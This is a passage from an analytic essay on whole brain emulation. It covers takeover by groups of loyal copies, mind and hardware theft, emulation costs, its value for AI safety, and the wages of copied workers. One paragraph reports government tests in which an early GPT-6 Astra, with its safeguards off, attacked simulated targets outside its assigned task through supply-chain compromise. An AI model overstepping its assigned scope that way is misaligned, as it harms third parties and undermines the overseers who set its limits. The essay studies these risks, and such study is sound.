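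The example understates how hard rebuilding might be. Retaliation on that scale would probably hit data centres and chip factories, and saved minds are no use without machines to run them. Emulations might also be unusually easy to bomb. Hanson expects fast ones to live close together, because signals take time to travel. He estimates that emulations running at sixteen times human speed could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay if they were within about 1,000 kilometres of each other, but at 256 times the limit would be about 60 kilometres. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if they all lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them all. The first emulations would run too slowly to need to live so close together, but only a few sites would have enough chips for them. A rival that feared being overtaken might attack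 those sites while it still could.

The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Treaties to limit dangerous technology often fail because each side worries that the other's inspectors might be spies and won't let them look around freely. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Regularly restoring the copies to earlier saved versions would prevent them from bringing military secrets home. If enough countries joined, the arrangement could grow into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power with no serious rivals.

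A singleton could stop competition that strips away human values. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which, Hanson has argued elsewhere, the winners would be those who used nearly all the resources they reached to expand faster. But if the singleton had bad values, nobody could remove it. Shulman concludes that emulation makes a singleton easier to form, which increases the risk of a bad one and reduces the risk from uncontrolled competition. He thinks the best approach may be to choose and educate the first emulated people carefully, before either process has gone far.

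### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman assumes. In both nature and human society, only small units share values closely. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species, and a team agrees more than a nation. If sharing values were easy and gave a large advantage, larger units should have done it too. People with identical values can also coordinate badly if they have different information or misunderstand one another.

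Shulman seems to treat values like a small file that engineers could store separately and copy into every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that values can be separated this way. As parts of the system adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting those changes could take a great deal of resources.

Regular deletion can also waste what copies learn. If one copy spends a year learning chemistry and another spends it learning law, nobody may know how to merge them into one person with both sets of skills. A superorganism that restarts everyone from a single saved mind must either discard most of this learning or settle for a generalist who is fairly good at every job but worse at each than a specialist would be. Selecting people for extreme loyalty might also make them less mentally agile, since human evolution has presumably already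 balanced loyalty against other abilities.

Hanson argues that most of the benefits are available through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulated person could agree before being copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. A society of emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another, and extending those rules to dealings among copies of the same person would cost little more. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would form a natural group and coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow until one of them runs the world.

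His reply is persuasive about a mature economy, where specialisation matters and groups compete for years, but less reassuring about the first months. A group trying to seize power would need to stay loyal only until it succeeded, so it could tolerate poor innovation for a while. It could also keep several specialised versions of its member and restart each from its own file. This would preserve more skills, but the versions' values would drift further apart the longer they trained separately.

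Speed differences could help a single group even without special loyalty. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. One person running 21 times faster than normal could replace the 21 bosses in the top three layers, removing the need for meetings to reach agreement among them. At the memo's limit of about five times human speed, one emulation could replace the top boss and the four below. A ruler could similarly use a fast emulation to control a large organisation without trusting many deputies.

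Hanson's alternative to superorganisms also depends on someone enforcing property rights, and therefore on computer security. If emulated people can steal computers or one another, contracts offer much less protection, and groups whose members trust each other completely gain an advantage.

### Stealing minds and stealing computers

A stolen emulation would be a person as well as valuable property. A thief could put copies to work without pay, interrogate them for passwords and secrets, or alter them until they obeyed. If an interrogation failed, the thief could start again with a fresh copy that did not know about earlier attempts. The original person could change every password but still be unable to recover the copies. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay from an institute that studies technology and ethics, discusses a worse case from Richard Morgan's novels,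 in which a sadist could use a stolen mind file to torture thousands of copies of someone indefinitely. Nothing about the technology rules this out.

Early emulations would be hard to steal. One mind would take up about two petabytes, which would take 18 or 19 days to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second, and a competent security team should notice that much traffic. An employee could instead carry the data out, but only on about a hundred large disk drives. To run a copy at normal speed, the thief would then need at least 10,000 advanced chips, which few organisations apart from governments and large technology companies could provide. Theft would become easier as hardware became cheaper and engineers learned to compress the data.

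Eckersley and Sandberg pay particular attention to the theft of computing time. They conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computers, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

One danger is that a group of emulated hackers could run copies of themselves on every data centre they broke into, and those copies could break into others. Suppose, using invented rates, that each emulation captured enough hardware each month to run 0.3 more copies, and owners recovered 20% of what the group controlled. The group would grow by 10% a month and roughly triple in a year. If owners recovered 40%, it would shrink. A modest change in security could therefore decide whether an attack died out or spread. Early attacks would be difficult because each emulation would need thousands of closely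 connected chips, but the group could grow without buying anything or persuading anyone.

Whether to publish emulation research also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness would make the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations. Open methods would let many groups create emulations and prevent one laboratory from gaining a long secret lead, and outsiders could look for faults in the software. If computers remain deeply insecure, publication could instead give a working method to whoever was best at stealing hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg found some arguments that good security was achievable, so they tentatively favoured open science and open-source software.

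Evidence from 2026 makes their optimistic condition harder to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that AI systems' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than its earlier trend. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. The Institute also tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task by first compromising software those targets relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

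A world with emulations and no AGI would probably contain systems at least this capable, even if governments had halted AI development to prevent AGI. Anyone responsible for emulated people would have to defend them against both these systems and emulated hackers.

These findings measure attacks more than the balance between attack and defence. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and can also add barriers. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting through each of four independent barriers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt. A hundred attempts would give about a 1% chance of at least one success, but 10,000 automated attempts would give a 63% chance. Two more such barriers would reduce that to about 1%. The calculation fails if one flaw opens several barriers at once, as compromised software from a common supplier might.

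A computing centre built for emulations might be secure even if ordinary networks were not, because it could have few outside connections, limits on how fast data can leave, and software that engineers had checked unusually thoroughly. For emulation to be safe in Eckersley and Sandberg's sense, though, property rights would have to hold fairly widely, because attackers could run stolen or home-made copies on any large cluster they captured. On present evidence, laboratories have a good reason to publish safety tests and security methods, but a much weaker reason to publish everything needed to run an emulation of a person.

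### Reasons to expect a milder transition than with AGI

An AGI might go from human ability to far beyond it, using methods no person could follow. Early emulations would start out thinking as people do. They might be numerous and, at first, up to five times faster than biological humans, but an army officer or auditor would have some idea of what they could do. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, mentions this familiarity as one possible reason for a slower transition. It also suggests that emulations may use hardware less efficiently than AI, which would leave a smaller hardware overhang. The discussion questions both reasons, and neither would help much if hardware had become extremely cheap by the time the science of emulation was ready.

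Emulations would be easier to deal with if they became dangerous because their motives would be familiar. Hanson expects emulated people to fall in love, argue and gossip, since they would remember being human. Governments could offer them money, legal rights or protection, and deter many of them with punishment. An AGI with alien aims might want nothing that people could offer. However, the first emulations would be a selected group, and someone willing to delete copies of themselves freely might care little about punishments that frighten everyone else. *Superintelligence 27* adds that an emulation good enough to do profitable work might not be accurate enough to preserve the original person's values.

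Emulations would probably also improve more slowly, as Eth expects. In the early period that Hanson analyses, nobody can combine useful parts of different brains or merge copies that have diverged. Operators can mostly choose only whom to copy and how fast to run the copies.

*Superintelligence 27* points out that a gradual transition gives more groups time to acquire emulations. This makes a sudden takeover by one group less likely, but it makes prolonged competition more likely, along with the pressure it creates to adopt harmful alterations. A milder transition could still end in a permanent loss. A dictatorship of loyal copies might leave biological humans alive but prevent them from ever choosing another government, and Shulman counts permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk.

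### Putting a rough number on the danger

No one has measured how likely these outcomes are, but a simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. The table gives invented probabilities of a catastrophe caused by emulated people before AGI exists.

| | Computers mostly secure | Computers easy to break into |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual arrival | 1% | 5% |
| Sudden arrival | 5% | 20% |

If there is a 70% chance that emulations arrive suddenly and, independently, a 60% chance that computers are easy to break into, the total risk is about 11%. More than three-quarters of that comes from sudden arrival combined with poor security, which has a 42% chance of happening and carries a 20% risk. Someone convinced by Shulman's account of superorganisms would raise the risk figures for sudden arrival, since one group could then gain a decisive lead, while someone who agrees with Hanson would lower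 them, especially where security is good enough for property rights to work.

If better security reduced the chance of vulnerable computers from 60% to 20%, the total risk would fall from 11% to about 6%. Reducing the chance of a sudden arrival from 70% to 30% would have almost the same effect but would be harder, because the suddenness depends largely on which scientific problem takes longest to solve. Laboratories and governments can start improving security now, and they need to protect their AI systems whether or not anyone emulates a brain.

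## Weighing what emulations could add once AGI exists

If AGI arrives first, as most forecasts imply, the first emulated people would appear perhaps a year or more later, when AI systems could already do most intellectual work. They would be useful mainly for jobs that specifically need a human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers four qualities that might set an emulated person apart: a particular identity and expertise, human values from the start, thinking with known limits, and the trust of other people. It dismisses the last two because engineers could more easily build limits into an AI system than get them from a copied brain, and biological people with AI tools could give the public much the same reassurance.

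Three proposals are based on an emulation's identity and human values. Emulated people might work as trusted researchers and overseers, one of them might be enhanced into an aligned superintelligence, or scientists might study an emulation to learn what human values are. How practical these proposals are depends largely on what an emulation costs and how fast it runs.

### What an emulated person would cost to run

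The memo starts from a detailed model that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. Each synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and each neuron takes 3.45 million a second:

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

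The total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, because synapses account for 98% of it. An H100 can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second, so the model would need 209,000 chips. The H100's fastest circuits would not help, since they multiply dense grids of numbers and a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. Moving the data would take even more chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would require around 9 million H100s, or 900,000 if clever programming cut the traffic tenfold.

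Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in most updates. A program could ignore the synapse until a signal arrives, then calculate in one step how its state has changed since the last signal. If that step takes about 100 operations and one signal arrives each second, the synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction.

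Computation for the whole model falls by a factor of only about 44, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and still need constant updating. Passing signals between thousands of chips would offset some of this reduction, so the memo estimates an overall factor of 10 to 50, with the lower end easier to defend. Nobody has published a test on nearly that many chips.

Memory now becomes the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse, even idle ones. Each synapse takes about 32 bytes, including the data needed for lasting change, so the whole brain takes roughly 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 44,000 of them, which the memo rounds to 40,000.

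The lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 chips assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. If the data for lasting change had to keep its full precision, the total would instead be about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. At $2 for each chip-hour, the memo's three cases cost:

| Chips | Weak synapses deleted | Cost of an hour at normal speed | Cost of a person-hour at five times normal speed |
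|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Most | $20,000 | Out of reach |
| 20,000 | Some | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | None | $80,000 | $16,000 |

The speed is limited by the need to keep all the chips synchronized. They have 100 microseconds for each update at normal speed and 20 at five times normal speed. In the 20,000-chip version, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to do the calculations, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times normal speed, the calculations alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available. The 10,000-chip version could not reach even five times normal speed, because each chip would handle twice as many neurons and need about 23 microseconds. At a hundred times normal speed, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, which is roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and return, so adding chips would not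 help.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An hour of the same person's work from the 20,000-chip emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much, or $8,000 to $40,000. The cost gap between the emulation and AI is far larger. A current frontier model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at that rate. Even if the model used a hundred times as many words to think the problem through, the memo would cost only a few dollars. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of such a model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips per copy.

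The hardware figures come from an appendix that the author describes as mostly written by Claude, and they have had little public criticism. Seth Herd replied to the memo on LessWrong, agreeing that emulation was unlikely to help with AGI risk and was a bad use of time and money, but he complained that almost nobody was reading the post.

### How many emulations could run at once

The memo takes its chip numbers from a forecast, which gave 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Better estimates now exist for the 2025 figure. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks chip sales through company accounts and analysts' reports. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming chips take about three months to install. Business Today's *Hidden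 AI cost* reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, 17.1 million by early 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a stock of 20 million chips grew at that rate for nine months, and the new chips then took three months to install, about 41 million would be running at the end of 2026. The memo's forecast therefore still looks reasonable.

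At 20,000 chips per emulation, the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025 could have run 800 emulations if they did nothing else. The 41 million projected for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000, and one per cent of those chips could run about 20. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's entire fleet in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 85 emulations.

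These counts are approximate, partly because they are based on H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit measures a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, but an emulation is limited by memory. A fleet of newer chips with more memory per operation could therefore run more emulations than the count suggests. Epoch AI's sales estimates are also typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

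The number will grow quickly if chip production does. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If each chip were equivalent to one H100, together they could run 10,000 emulations, 2 million copies of an AI system that needed 100 chips per copy, or 12.5 to 25 million copies of today's models.

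### Copying trusted people as researchers and overseers

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine a plan by the researcher known as davidad to create human emulations before 2040 if funding were unlimited. The introduction suggests that a project could run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. It compares this with OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment scientist, and suggests that an emulated human might offer a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

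Suppose a government gives such a project 1% of the world's chips, enough to run 20 emulations. If they work around the clock at five times human speed, with rested copies replacing tired ones, they would do the work of about 440 full-time human researchers. The computing would cost $7 billion a year. The same money would employ about 17,500 human experts at $200 an hour.

The emulations could still be worth the money if the right experts were rare. A government could not hire 17,500 people as good as the best 20, and extra staff do little to speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. An emulated mathematician could spend ten subjective years on a single proof in two calendar years. To justify the cost, the project would have to find work that needs such a person, that biological researchers could not finish in time, and that no one could safely give to AI.

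AI systems are already contributing to research. According to Epoch AI, 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. These figures do not measure alignment research, where a system with bad motives could give wrong answers without anyone noticing. But in mathematics and some kinds of programming, people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. Emulated researchers would have the greatest advantage over AI systems on questions where checking an answer is as hard as finding it.

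Oversight would be especially expensive. An emulated person who reads 250 words a minute at normal speed could, running five times faster, read 75,000 words in an hour, at a cost of $40,000. A language model could produce that much text for about $1 to $3. Human overseers, emulated or not, could therefore read only a small sample, and other AI systems would have to choose what to show them. An emulated overseer would be more useful for a few consequential decisions, such as whether to let a system control a power grid, especially if waiting for a committee of biological humans would be dangerous.

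A 2022 forum post argued that digital people would make AI safer partly because they would be much cheaper to consult than biological people, so developers could involve a person in many more decisions. At the memo's prices, however, running an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a $200-an-hour expert. If the cost of suitable hardware halved every two years, closing that gap would take roughly 11 to 15 years, and AI systems would also become cheaper over that period.

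The post was mainly about a world in which digital people arrived before AGI, and some of its other arguments depend on that order. For instance, it suggested that companies would have less reason to build AI if digital people could already do the work. That reason for delay no longer applies once AGI exists. The post also predicted that digital people would lead governments to watch large computers more closely, because criminals could enslave stolen copies. If AGI came first, it would already have given governments strong reasons to watch these computers.

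### Enhancing an emulated person

A human mind at normal human ability might be too weak to protect anyone from a dangerous superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that an emulated person could raise their own intelligence and then somehow stop AGI from killing everyone. The hope is that the emulation would become superintelligent but still care about people because it began as a person.

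The memo raises two objections. First, such a project would need time to catch up with AI systems that were already more capable and easier to improve, so everyone else would have to stop improving those systems. Second, if a common drug can alter someone's personality, changes large enough to make that person far more intelligent could alter much more. The author thinks these effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI system whose design is controlled by engineers.

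In a forum discussion, someone who had proposed building simulated humans without a scan suggested a cautious procedure. The simulated people would at first work as ordinary researchers, without modifying themselves. Later, one volunteer would become slightly more intelligent while the others monitored her. She would describe her ideal world in detail, perhaps under a reliable lie detector.

The proposer admitted that this could still end badly but thought it more hopeful than training language models ever more intensively to solve problems. The proposer believed that language models resemble people because they learn from human writing, but that rewarding them for solving mathematics and programming problems moves them further from human thought. Nobody knows, on this view, what goals they will end up with. A critic answered that simulated people would face the same commercial pressures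 as AI systems. Developers once imagined keeping those systems isolated from the internet, but connecting them was too valuable.

The critic also thought that people who routinely created and killed copies of themselves would come to value life differently. The proposer accepted the point and suggested saving copies instead of deleting them, since computing would probably be scarcer than storage. The memo's prices support this. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 3.5-petabyte copy would cost $70,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running the central version for two hours.

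Caution would take time, however. If the volunteer made 20 small improvements and lived with each for a subjective year before the next, the process would take four calendar years at five times human speed. A project racing AI developers would not have that long. Before relying on this plan, people would need evidence from animals that large gains in ability can leave social behaviour intact, and a way to slow everyone else down.

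### Studying an emulation to learn about human values

Scientists could also study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to align other AI systems. The emulation wouldn't need to do research or hold any power. This might take only a few emulations, so the cost would matter less. But people's values differ, and according to the memo, a representative sample would require scanning more brains, which would destroy them.

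The author doubts the results would be worth waiting for. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from people's writing. Researchers can also interview biological people and run experiments with them. If circuits for reward or compassion turn out to matter, neuroscientists should find them during the research, long before anyone completes an emulation.

Interviewers cannot return a biological person to exactly the same state and ask again. With an emulation, researchers could give a thousand copies the same arguments in different orders and see whether their conclusions agreed. If each copy spent an hour on the question, the experiment would cost $8 million to $40 million, depending on the speed. The results could show how much a person's considered opinion depends on accidents such as which argument came first. Researchers would still have to show that AI developers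 could use the answer and that it came early enough to affect their decisions.

Some people hope for a long reflection, a more ambitious project in which humanity would spend decades or centuries deciding what it values before doing anything irreversible. Emulated people could start this sooner by thinking faster. For one emulated person, a century of reflection would take 20 calendar years and cost about $7 billion. The author considers this the hardest use because nobody could easily tell whether the person's opinions had matured or the emulation had drifted.

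### Cheaper copies and minds built without a scan

Engineers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulated person, a process called distillation. The brain's cognitive work may need far less computing than a detailed biological simulation does. The memo cites a central estimate by Carlsmith (2020) of 10¹⁵ operations a second for that work, about a thousandth of what the simulation needs. If distillation cut the cost by the same factor, an hour of running time would cost about $40 instead of $40,000, well below the price of a human expert.

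Training would be easiest if engineers could copy the activity of each brain region separately, because the emulation would supply detailed data every moment. They would learn far less from each hour if they could use only what the person said and did. The author guesses that engineers could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost. But to capture how someone's beliefs change over years, they might have to run the full emulation through years of experience. Ten years of experience at five times human speed would cost about $700 million and put a person through a decade of life to produce training data.

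Distillation also weakens the reason for using an emulation. The full emulation follows the original brain's internal rules, while the distilled copy learns to give similar outputs, much as a language model does. The copy might have the person's opinions and manner but behave differently in situations its training didn't cover. To check for this, its makers would need to run both versions through the same unfamiliar experiences for months and compare them. A test that lasted a year for the emulated person would cost about $70 million.

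According to the memo, AI designed for a particular job will probably remain cheaper than even a distilled person. Evolution was limited to the materials of living cells, and much of the brain does things that abstract thought does not need. A faithful copy would keep many of these inefficiencies. Distilled people would therefore be unlikely to win ordinary work from AI, but they could still be useful if governments wanted human judgement for a few important decisions.

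One proposal, scanless emulation, is to simulate human biology well enough to produce people on a computer without scanning anyone. This would avoid the scan's cost and the volunteer's death. One critic replied that simulating a whole organ system is harder than the medical problems AI might solve first, such as designing highly targeted cancer vaccines, and that work on those problems would also attract more money.

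An emulated person not based on a brain scan would have no earlier life for friends and colleagues to describe. If the mind had to grow up in a simulation, 20 years of childhood and education would take four calendar years at five times human speed and cost about $1.4 billion in computing. Mistakes could also badly damage the child. Anyone proposing this would have to show that a simulated animal can develop normally from infancy, and that raising simulated humans is more than a slower way to train an AI with uncertain values.

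### If governments agree to halt AI development

A halt in AI development would change the comparison, because emulated people would no longer have to compete with AI that keeps improving. In the memo's scenario, the halt begins once AI can help build emulations, and building them takes 12 months. Emulated researchers could then try to solve alignment before development resumed. If the halt lasted three years, each emulation could do up to ten years of work in the remaining two.

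A halt might also free chips that companies had been using to train AI. But inspectors enforcing it would be looking for the kind of computing centre an emulation needs. A building with 20,000 advanced chips could run one emulated person or train a forbidden AI system, so inspectors would need a reliable way to tell which it was doing.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would shorten the later work by about 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, for example, that money would be about 15% of the field's spending, and so would account for about 15% of the two months the whole field might save.

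Finishing 0.3 months sooner matters only if the halt would otherwise collapse in that short period. Let *T* be the time needed to build an emulation, Δ the time saved, and *h* the chance per month that the halt collapses. The extra chance of finishing in time is:

e^(−*hT*) − e^(−*h*(*T* + Δ)) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The first term is the chance that the halt survives long enough for the faster project, and the second is the same chance for the slower one. The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means a halt with an average length equal to the building time. With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. Other halts give less:

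| Average length of halt | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 percentage points |

A short halt would probably collapse before either project finished, and a long one would give both enough time. The formula also implies that, even with a halt of the ideal length, an investment would have to cut the building time by more than a quarter to raise the chance of success by ten percentage points.

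The 12-month assumption also matters. If governments stopped AI development near today's level, emulation might take decades, and $100 million might save more than 0.3 months. But the best possible gain depends on the fraction of the building time saved, so saving six months out of 20 years would add no more than saving 0.3 months out of one year.

### The return on money spent now

Since the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length, the memo uses a gain of 0.3 percentage points. It then guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and a further 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a halt if they were. Finally, it assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. For $100 million, the expected reduction is:

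0.10 × 0.10 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, but the return falls as the investment grows. The memo estimates 1.5 basis points per billion for the first $10 million and 0.05 per billion for an investment of $1 billion, because a small field cannot use that much money efficiently. The author thinks spending $10 million might be worthwhile but spending $1 billion would not be.

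The two 10% guesses have no data behind them. Keeping everything else the same for a $100 million investment, the return in basis points per billion dollars would be:

| Chance that emulations are useful | 1% chance of a halt | 10% chance of a halt | 50% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The highest result is 2,500 times the lowest. If both chances were 50%, even the $1 billion investment would return about 1.25 basis points per billion, close to the memo's estimate of the rate for the first $10 million. Someone who thinks governments are likely to stop AI and trusts emulated people much more than AI systems could therefore accept the rest of the calculation and support a large programme.

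The estimate of 0.3 months is also open to challenge. It assumes that AI would soon supersede most earlier work, but *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* identifies steps that would be hard to automate, such as building equipment, running experiments and working out what a model is missing. An early start on those steps would save the most time.

One early project could use brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan the organoid, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduced the recording. Davidad gives a roughly 70% chance that difficulty in measuring the proteins in neurons' membranes will block the plan. Working with organoids might reveal which proteins a scan has to record.

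If $100 million spent this way let a later project skip one two-month batch of experiments, and the memo's other guesses stayed the same, the return would be about 2 basis points per billion dollars, nearly seven times the memo's estimate. Nobody knows whether organoids would save that much time. They do not behave like a whole animal, so a model could match an organoid's activity and still miss something important about memory or character.

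The calculation covers only the benefit during the transition to AGI, not any longer-term value of emulated people, harm to the emulations themselves, or harm from spillover. By the memo's separate estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. If delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from those 0.8 days would exceed the research's benefit of 0.03 basis points. If both of the 10% guesses were raised to 50%, the estimated benefit would exceed the harm unless a year's delay lowered the risk by more than about 3.4 percentage points.

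## Working out how humans fare among emulations and AI systems

If emulated people eventually became cheap enough to be common, they would compete with biological humans and AI systems for much of the same work. Biological humans would probably lose most of that competition, but they might still prosper, depending on what they owned and whether they could keep it.

### Wages in an economy of copies

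Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most detailed account of an economy of emulations, though Eth points out that it assumes emulations arrive long before any other kind of AGI. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains that the age begins when emulations are cheap enough to replace humans in almost every job, and ends when the economy changes again into something he does not try to predict.

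Skilled people earn high wages today partly because nobody can quickly produce more of them. Copying would remove that limit. If emulated lawyers earned far more than their computers cost, someone could copy a good one, rent another computer and charge clients slightly less. Others would do the same until the difference had almost gone. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would then have three parts:

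wage = computer rent + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium

The premium over subsistence is whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. In a comment on Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that emulations would typically earn about 10% more than subsistence.

Suppose a computer for one emulation rents for $2 an hour and training a tax lawyer costs $1 million. If there are 1,000 copies and each works 5,000 hours, training adds 20 cents an hour. With a premium of another 20 cents, the wage is $2.40. A biological lawyer would need $12.50 an hour just to recover the same $1 million over an 80,000-hour career, before paying for food. Hanson agrees that a minimum wage could raise emulations' pay, but employers might respond by running the copies in another country.

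Biological humans could not live on $2.40 an hour in most rich countries. Hanson expects them to live on what they own, since they would own all the land, shares and patents at the start. If the economy doubled every month, as he assumes, and investments grew equally fast, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone who started with no investments would have no wealth and no job. *Life after work*, an essay by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, makes a similar forecast for full automation in general. According to the essay, even small holdings would pay for a comfortable retirement, but people who own almost nothing might starve unless governments support them. A government could fund that support by taxing the new wealth, but only if the wealth was in its own country.

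### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), made ten criticisms of Hanson's book, the harshest of its prediction that the economy would double every month. Hanson had given two arguments for this. First, a 3D printer can already print about half its own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in about five weeks. Second, growth sped up greatly when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of that size would make the economy double every week to month.

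Caplan answered that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce materials, would slow growth, and that an economy growing this fast would run into new ones faster and faster. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied on Econlib that people could have used the same reasoning to rule out the earlier jumps. But two jumps are a very small sample, and a printer is much simpler to reproduce than a chip factory.

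The growth rate matters a great deal to people who live on investments. If the economy doubled every seven or eight years instead of every fifteen, $1,000 would grow to only about $1,100 in a year. At that rate, wages would probably also fall more slowly, because factories would be making fewer computers to run emulations. Biological humans would do worst if there was a large hardware overhang, because their wages could collapse within months while most of their investments grew at an ordinary pace.

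Caplan also thinks Hanson is wrong to call humans marginalised, since nobody pities General Motors' shareholders for not assembling cars. The two economists differ here mainly in wording. In an earlier conversation that Caplan reported on Econlib, they agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but that humans would still consume far more than that. Caplan complains that the book has very little about how humans would live. Hanson replied that little would happen to them in the year or two that the age lasts. Caplan found this bizarre, since people who became rich and idle almost overnight might change how many children they had, how they voted and how they competed for status.

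Another objection, from Caplan, is that employers would copy the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with little private life. He therefore dismisses Hanson's discussion of emulations' love lives and religions. In a shorter version of his argument on Econlib (2016), he concludes that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI. If he is right, biological humans would have less to fear from emulated workers, but those workers would also have fewer of the human qualities that might justify hiring them.

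Caplan is more pessimistic than Hanson about how employers would treat emulations. Hanson doubts that most emulations would be slaves, because threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work and do not motivate today's most productive people. Caplan points out that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Slave owners have often set quotas badly because they did not know how much each person could do, but an owner with thousands of copies of one worker would know this very accurately. This argument is most convincing for work that is easy to measure. An owner could not easily set a quota for good judgement, and an emulated person under threat would have a strong motive to deceive.

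### Adding AI that costs less than the computer

Cheap AI would undercut emulated workers, just as they had undercut biological ones. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper pays $2 an hour for her computer and takes an hour to check a set of accounts. If an AI system can do the same check for 20 cents, competition will push the price down to about 20 cents. That would cover only a tenth of her computer costs, so she could not compete even if she asked for no pay beyond those costs. She would keep the job only if the AI's full cost was higher than hers, for example because its mistakes cost $3 per set of accounts to fix.

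A biological bookkeeper is in a slightly better position because of comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain international trade. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind argues that even if machines are better at every task, leaving people idle is wasteful, and people should do the tasks in which the machines' lead is smallest.

As an invented example, suppose that AI running on the $2-an-hour computer can check ten sets of accounts or write two eulogies in an hour, and a biological human can check one set or write one eulogy. If she writes a eulogy, she frees half an hour of computer time, worth $1, so an employer could pay her up to $1. An emulated person would gain nothing by doing the same, because she would use the computer for an hour to write one eulogy when AI could have written two. A biological human can therefore find some work even if AI is better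 at everything, but an emulation has to produce more than AI would on the same hardware.

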